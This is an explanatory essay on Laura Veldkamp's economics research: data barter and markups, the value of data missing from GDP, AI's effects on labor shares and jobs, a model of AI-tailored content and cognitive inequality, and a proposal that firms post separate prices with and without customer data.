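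This may help settle a dispute about whether competition has declined. Markups on individual products have been fairly stable, while firm and industry markups have risen. Eeckhout, Jan De Loecker and Gabriel Unger had earlier found that changes in composition account for two-thirds of the rise in industry markups. The gap between sales-weighted and cost-weighted markups has also widened since the early 1980s. According to a newer abstract, Eeckhout and Veldkamp's calibrated model accounts for 82% of the growth in that gap between 2010 and 2020.

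The model's fit does not show that data caused the growth. Eeckhout and Veldkamp cite an experiment with more direct evidence that data changes what firms sell. A bank gave small and medium-sized firms information about their competitors' sales, and the firms that used it raised their revenue by 4.5% to 9%, partly by finding more profitable opportunities.

The two economists also deliberately held each firm's power over prices fixed to isolate the effect of data, an assumption they call "surely wrong". Their results therefore show that markups are an unreliable measure of market power, but not that market power has stayed the same. In discussion slides also titled *Data and Markups*, the economist Maarten De Ridder (2024) contrasted the view that data may help firms extract more from consumers with the view that it may help them make more efficient decisions, and he read the paper as support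 for the second. But data barter can also hide market power, because a firm that takes payment in data charges a lower price, so its markup understates what it receives.

### Paying partly with data

Veldkamp developed the idea of barter further with Isaac Baley of Pompeu Fabra. In *The partial data barter trades of the digital economy*, a Brookings Institution report from April 2024, they argued that free apps are only a small part of data barter. Some Whole Foods customers, for example, can get a discount by scanning a code that links their groceries to their online profile. Loyalty cards and frequent flier programs work similarly.

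Baley and Veldkamp concluded that most firms pay for data rather than steal it, and they based proposals about personal data on this view. But they accepted that customers may still get a bad deal. The payment is a discount from the price the firm would have charged without the data, and nobody observes that price. Many people doubt that they gain from the exchange. In a December 2021 American survey cited by Baley and Veldkamp, six in ten people said companies benefit more than individuals do, and only 15% said customers profit.

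Estimates of what consumers gain from free digital goods also vary widely. Baley and Veldkamp cite studies with estimates of 5.5% and about 0.29% of American output. Neither figure measures the value of data, since a free map may be worth far more to its users than their data is worth to its maker.

Gillian Tett, a *Financial Times* journalist whom Baley and Veldkamp cite, described the data economy as a barter economy in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replied in *No, the Data Economy Is Not a Barter Economy* (2021) that free services make money from advertisers, who pass on the cost in the prices of their products. GDP therefore already includes that cost, as it does for free television. This is a good objection when firms use data to sell advertising, but it doesn't apply when a supermarket uses customers' records to manage its own stock.

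Baley and Veldkamp's book *The Data Economy* (2025) brought together tools from macroeconomics and finance for studying data. Veldkamp drew on it in a February 2025 talk, which Pablo Balsinde, a doctoral student in Stockholm, summarized in *The Missing Value of Firms' Data*. According to Balsinde, she described three ways to value data. First, an economist can treat data like a machine and add up the future profits it makes possible, as in her model with Farboodi. Second, an economist can look at how many data workers a firm hires and what it pays them, then infer how much data would make those choices sensible. The third way is to estimate the revenue that data brings in, as she had done for investors in *Valuing Financial Data*.

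The third method is difficult when nobody outside a firm knows how it uses its data. Veldkamp therefore judged the data by how well the firm predicts. Her work with Guillermo Ordoñez of the University of Pennsylvania produced a preliminary estimate that the average firm had data worth $43 million, or 14% of its annual revenue.

### How much data is missing from GDP

If data makes firms more productive, GDP should already include some of its value through their higher output. In the talk, Veldkamp gave two reasons why GDP still mismeasures that value. First, firms will also sell that future output partly in exchange for data, so its price will again be too low. Second, the value appears in GDP when firms use the data rather than when they collect it, which can make productivity growth look slower than it is.

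The size of the gap is uncertain. Farboodi and Veldkamp used their model to estimate that American GDP should have been 3% to 6% higher each year between 2003 and 2018. *The Missing Value of Data* (2026), which Veldkamp wrote with Ordoñez and the Columbia economist Ankit Bhutani, puts the figure at about 1.5% and finds that it stayed fairly stable for two decades. The paper is forthcoming in the *NBER Macroeconomics Annual*.

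Their estimate counts the value of new data, D, twice. In their example, someone gives a shop $1 worth of data in exchange for $1 worth of food, and no money changes hands. If the two had paid each other in cash, GDP would have included $1 of consumption and $1 of investment in data. It includes neither, so the missing amount is 2D.

That assumes customers receive the full value of their data. If firms have market power and charge a markup of μ, Bhutani and colleagues assume that customers receive only D/μ, so the missing amount is (1 + 1/μ) × D. Their main estimate implies that D is 0.75% of GDP. With a markup of 1.5, the total would fall from 1.5% of GDP to 1.25%, and if customers received nothing, it would be 0.75%. The older estimate counted the data only once, so the comparable figure is 0.75%, and the older estimate was four to eight times as high.

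To estimate D, they compared the annual revenue forecast that each firm published early in the year with a simple statistical forecast based on its revenue the year before. The difference in precision measures what the firm knows from its own data. For example, if the firm's forecast has an error variance of 4 and the simple one has a variance of 10, their precisions are 0.25 and 0.1, and the firm's data accounts for the difference of 0.15. The authors then used the relationship between forecast errors and profits to convert precision into dollars. They used a model to separate the effect of data on profits from the reverse effect, since profitable firms also make more sales and so collect more data.

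They assume that a firm that is good at predicting demand, costs and stock will also be good at predicting revenue. They don't claim that firms collect data mainly to forecast revenue. As a check, they looked at firms that employed more data workers. Those firms' forecasts improved, and better forecasts had a significant effect on profits, but the number of data workers did not.

In *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"*, John Fernald (2026), an INSEAD economist who spent decades in the Federal Reserve System, praised the method but disputed the estimate. He pointed out that half of the 1.5% is assumed. Bhutani and colleagues measured the investment in data, then assumed that customers had received the same amount through barter. But if a pharmacy normally charges $10 for a bottle of shampoo and gives a loyalty-card holder two for $10, the national accounts correctly record two bottles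 at $5 each, and no consumption is missing. In another discussion of Bhutani and colleagues' paper, Papanikolaou (2026) noted that the national accounts miss most other intangible investment too. Data differs from other intangibles because of the barter, which Bhutani and colleagues did not measure.

Fernald considered even 0.75% too high, because the method treats widely available news as the firms' private data. Firms issued most of their 2008 forecasts between January and March of that year, when the public could already see the economy weakening, but the simple forecast used only 2007 revenue. Fernald cut the estimate by a third, an adjustment he called somewhat subjective, to about 0.5% of GDP.

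Fernald also argued that better revenue forecasts are "surely not the most important" way missing data affects GDP. Google's data, for example, is valuable mainly because the whole business is built on it, and only slightly because it helps predict revenue. By comparison, he cited a 2026 estimate from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP, that databases firms build for their own use would add about 3% to GDP.

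## Findings and public views on AI, work and personal data, 2024–2026

Veldkamp and Simona Abis, a finance economist then at Columbia, studied who receives the income from data, using the investment management industry as a test case. In *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production* (2024), they predicted that AI and other big data technologies would reduce the industry's labor share, the part of income that goes to workers, by 5%. They compared this change to the industrial revolution.

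### How hiring reveals data

Abis and Veldkamp used the hiring-based method that Veldkamp later described in her 2025 talk. In comments for Walden's *Does the Rise of AI Compare to the Industrial Revolution?* (2024), a Columbia research brief, she said hiring let them "follow the trail of breadcrumbs".

In an October 2021 draft, Abis and Veldkamp (2021) sorted 308,600 job advertisements from 812 employers by the words in them. Some advertisements were for data managers, who clean and organize data. The rest were for analysts, who turn data into knowledge with either machine learning or older statistical methods. Abis and Veldkamp estimated each firm's staff from its advertisements, the share of vacancies that firms fill and the rate at which workers leave. They took wages from PayScale, a salary website.

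Data managers add to a firm's data each month, while its existing data loses some of its value. To estimate how much data firms started with, Abis and Veldkamp calculated the amount that would best explain their later hiring if they were maximizing profits. They then modelled the production of knowledge as

K = A × D^α × L^(1−α)

K is the value of knowledge, D is the firm's data, L is the number of analysts and A is productivity. The exponent α measures how much additional data increases K, and 1 − α is the share of K that goes to analysts. In a March 2022 draft, Abis and Veldkamp estimated α at 0.816 for the older methods and 0.867 for machine learning. Doubling a firm's data without hiring more analysts would therefore produce 76% more knowledge with the older methods and 82% more with machine learning.

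These estimates imply that analysts' share falls from 18.4% to 13.3%. The "5%" is a drop of about five percentage points, or more than a quarter of their earlier share. Data owners receive the rest and pay their data managers out of it.

Analysts' total pay can rise even when their share falls. Out of every $100 of knowledge, analysts receive $18.40 with the older methods and $13.30 with machine learning, so their total pay rises if firms produce at least 38% more knowledge. The investment management industry grew fast enough. Its number of AI analysts rose from 350 to 4,537 between 2015 and 2018, and its number of traditional analysts did not fall. In slides from August 2022, Abis and Veldkamp estimated that the value of firms' data grew by 39% over the same period.

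The comparison with the industrial revolution is more about owners than workers. Abis and Veldkamp cite historians who found that capital's share of English income rose by 5 to 20 percentage points between about 1760 and 1870, and the increase in data owners' share is at the low end of that range. But much of capital's gain came at the expense of landowners. In the study with the largest increase, labor's share fell by only 2 points, so a loss of 5 points for workers would be large by comparison.

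The estimate also depends on how quickly data loses value. For their main figure, Abis and Veldkamp assume that it loses 3% a month. At 1%, which they consider about as realistic, their table shows the labor share falling by 23 points, although in the text they describe the effect as only twice the main estimate. They left computers out of the model and argued that this would matter only if the two technologies relied on them to different degrees. Machine learning generally needs more computing power, so some of the income they attribute to data may belong to the owners of computers.

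Abis and Veldkamp chose investment management because it adopted AI early, produces mainly knowledge and describes its jobs in consistent terms. Veldkamp told Walden that finance was "not a perfect example" but could serve as "the canary in the coal mine". The shift in income towards data owners could well occur in other industries that analyse data similarly. The positive finding about jobs is harder to generalize because it depended on how fast investment management was growing. It also reflects 2015–2018, before firms had generative AI that could write code and reports.

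### Jobs and market power

*AI and the Future of Labor Markets*, Veldkamp's contribution to the Jackson Hole symposium in August 2025, answered "Not Yet" to the question of whether AI was displacing jobs. According to figures she cited from the AI company Anthropic, only 4% of jobs used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, and about a third used it for a quarter of them. Such limited use makes mass displacement unlikely, but the figures do not measure what happens in the jobs that use AI most.

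Her evidence on employment came from a study of about 3,000 German firms, which she did with the economists Lindenlaub and Oh using a survey and administrative records. She showed a chart comparing employment growth at firms that adopted AI with growth at firms that did not. It ends in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it cannot show the effects of the generative AI that most people now worry about.

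On another slide, Veldkamp wrote that AI adoption improves workers' job security. According to the figures beneath, 67% of workers at firms with AI had no concerns about their job security, compared with 66% at other firms. A one-point gap is too small to support her claim, and even a larger one might reflect differences that existed before the firms adopted AI.

The difference was clearer for job changes within a company, which 15% of workers at firms with AI had made in the past year, compared with 8% elsewhere. Veldkamp gave two possible reasons: firms use AI to predict where they will need workers, and workers learn new skills when new technology arrives. She reported no evidence of wage cuts.

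Ayşegül Şahin, an economist in the audience, asked whether these results were specific to Germany, since American firms put much less effort into retraining. Veldkamp agreed that the retraining might not carry over, according to the Kansas City Fed's transcript of the session, *General Discussion*. She was more interested in the predictions. Firms everywhere must decide how to allocate workers without knowing what they will need, which she compared to managing a portfolio.

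Evidence from 2026 supports her answer for firms' own staff. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues found that AI raised labor productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment, though they considered the longer-term effects uncertain. But a firm can keep all its employees and still hire fewer freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of spending data from the payments company Ramp, found that some firms had replaced online contract workers with AI, though this finding does not extend to total employment.

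Many workers expect worse. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

At Jackson Hole, the growth economist Chad Jones asked the speakers to imagine another decade of equally rapid progress. Veldkamp replied that AI could in theory do every job, but that it needs so much power that people would remain cheaper for some. She argued that economists should think about comparative advantage, which means using AI where its lead is greatest and leaving other work to people, even if AI is better at everything.

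This is a reason to expect that people will still have work, but not that it will pay well. If AI can do a task for $5 worth of electricity and computing, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $5 for the same result. If the cost of AI falls to 50 cents, so does the most a person can earn from the task. Veldkamp suggested that some people might instead earn a wage as data producers, by letting firms track their keystrokes or eye movements.

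Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, asked whether data would become less valuable as AI developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and needs less existing data. Veldkamp answered that the earliest data had been the most valuable, but that new products and habits keep creating a need for more data. This fits her model with Farboodi, in which knowledge goes out of date. Her answer suits a retailer predicting demand better than a developer whose model can generate its own experience.

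Veldkamp expects how the gains are divided to depend largely on competition. If firms compete, better predictions make their workers more productive, so wages and hiring should rise and prices should fall. A monopolist can use the same data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less, and may cut jobs to keep its goods scarce. The data feedback loop also makes competition harder to maintain. She warned that privacy rules can add to the problem, since a ban on selling or sharing data leaves small firms with too little data.

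### Content matched to ability

When people pay nothing for information, as on social media, it is hard to show that a firm is abusing market power. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Inequality* (2025), Veldkamp and Indira Puri of New York University looked for a different kind of harm, and argued that AI lets firms give people content that is too easy for them, which widens differences in cognitive ability. The paper is forthcoming in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*.

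The model assumes that thinking is like exercise, so people who deal with complex information get better at it, and that AI helps firms predict how much complexity each person can handle. A firm offers a product such as email or search together with content such as news or advertisements, and wants as many users as possible. Users dislike content that is far above or below their level. A firm without AI has to show everyone the same content, while a firm with AI can match it to each user.

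Suppose two people have abilities of 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each person's future ability is 80% of their current ability plus 20% of the complexity of the content they see. If both see content of complexity 0.5, their abilities become 0.34 and 0.66, so the gap narrows from 0.4 to 0.32. If AI instead gives each person content at their own level, their abilities don't change and the gap stays at 0.4, leaving more inequality than if both had seen the same content.

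Puri and Veldkamp conclude that the less able person is worse off, but they measure welfare only by the benefits of later ability and leave out that person's greater enjoyment of the easier content. Children also lose in their model, because firms without AI aim their content at adults, who have more money to spend, and children benefit from the challenge. Puri and Veldkamp acknowledge that some content may be too difficult for readers to learn from, but reply that firms would still have no reason to choose the level that teaches people most.

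Over a longer period, the model predicts that everyone's ability declines. Firms never know a person's ability exactly, and users mind content that is too hard much more than content that is too easy, so firms aim a little low. In the example, content 0.05 below a person's level reduces their ability by 0.01 each period, and the losses add up until both people reach the lowest level the model allows. Puri and Veldkamp call these predictions speculative and note that people might start to exercise their minds for health or pleasure, as many now exercise their bodies.

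Puri and Veldkamp's evidence is thin, and they call some of it "anecdotal" in their abstract. They scored the difficulty of about 12,000 Facebook posts by the two main American political parties and found that the variation within each month grew over time. This is consistent with the parties writing for different audiences, but one cannot tell from the posts who read them or why they changed. Most posts were also very short, averaging about 25 words, which makes such scores unreliable.

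Puri and Veldkamp also cite an international test of adults, in which average literacy fell in 19 of 27 countries and regions over about a decade. They note that Facebook was expanding rapidly at the time. But scores rose in Finland and Denmark, where people also use social media. The other studies they cite are about people who use AI to help with their own work, which is a different possible problem from firms choosing content that is too easy. In one, 54 students wrote essays with or without ChatGPT, and those who used it showed less brain activity linked to attention and creative thought.

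Early studies of AI at work point in the opposite direction. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) noted in *Equalizer or amplifier?* that generative AI had raised productivity more for less skilled workers than for highly skilled ones. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) found that AI reduces inequality even after accounting for the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers.

Both findings could be true, because these studies measure what people achieve with AI, while Puri and Veldkamp are concerned with what people can do without it. Lombardi (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI can equalize not eliminate fundamental abilities*, arguing that AI helps less educated people carry out tasks but does not make their underlying abilities equal. How much the loss of ability matters depends on how often people have to think without help, for example when they vote or judge a financial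 product.

Puri and Veldkamp present their argument as a new consideration for AI regulation but do not propose a specific rule. The harm would be hard to regulate because users prefer the easier content in the moment. More competition, which Veldkamp recommends for other data problems, might not help either, because rival firms would also attract users by offering comfortable content.

### Showing people what their data is worth

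In *The Hidden Price of Data*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Veldkamp (2025) argued that regulators should make firms post two prices, one that includes the right to use the customer's data and one for a private purchase. The café in the earlier example of data barter would charge $3.50 for a coffee with data and $4 without. Customers would see that their data earned them 50 cents and could decide whether that was enough.

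Most customers currently have no such choice. Veldkamp compares them to tourists who pay the equivalent of $18 for a $3 lunch on their first day in a foreign country. Unlike tourists, who soon learn what lunch should cost, people who sell their data have no way to learn what price it should bring.

Two prices would also help statisticians, who could add up the discounts to find out what firms pay for data. That might answer Fernald's objection that the GDP estimate merely assumes these payments. Veldkamp says prices on existing data marketplaces are a poor substitute because firms keep their most valuable data for themselves.

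When Veldkamp raised the idea at Jackson Hole, Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that it would take a lot of regulation, perhaps heavy-handed. She answered that firms could set the private price as high as they liked and pass on any extra cost. If a firm asked a million dollars for a private pen, she said, a competitor would see an opportunity to sell one for less.

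This reply works for pens and coffee, which many firms can sell, but is weaker for a large online platform, which the data feedback loop protects from new competitors. If the platform set a very high private price, the difference between its two prices would not show what the data was worth, and almost everyone would keep giving their data away. The proposal would therefore be least effective where firms have the most market power, unless regulators also limited the private price, a limit Veldkamp opposes.

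She returned to the subject in an interview with the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd* on 30 September 2026. According to a summary by the news aggregator Drimble, *Topeconome Laura Veldkamp* (2026), she said that someone who buys a backpack on Amazon pays for part of it with data, and that data gives large companies an advantage. None of these papers, talks or articles deals with AI safety or catastrophic risk.
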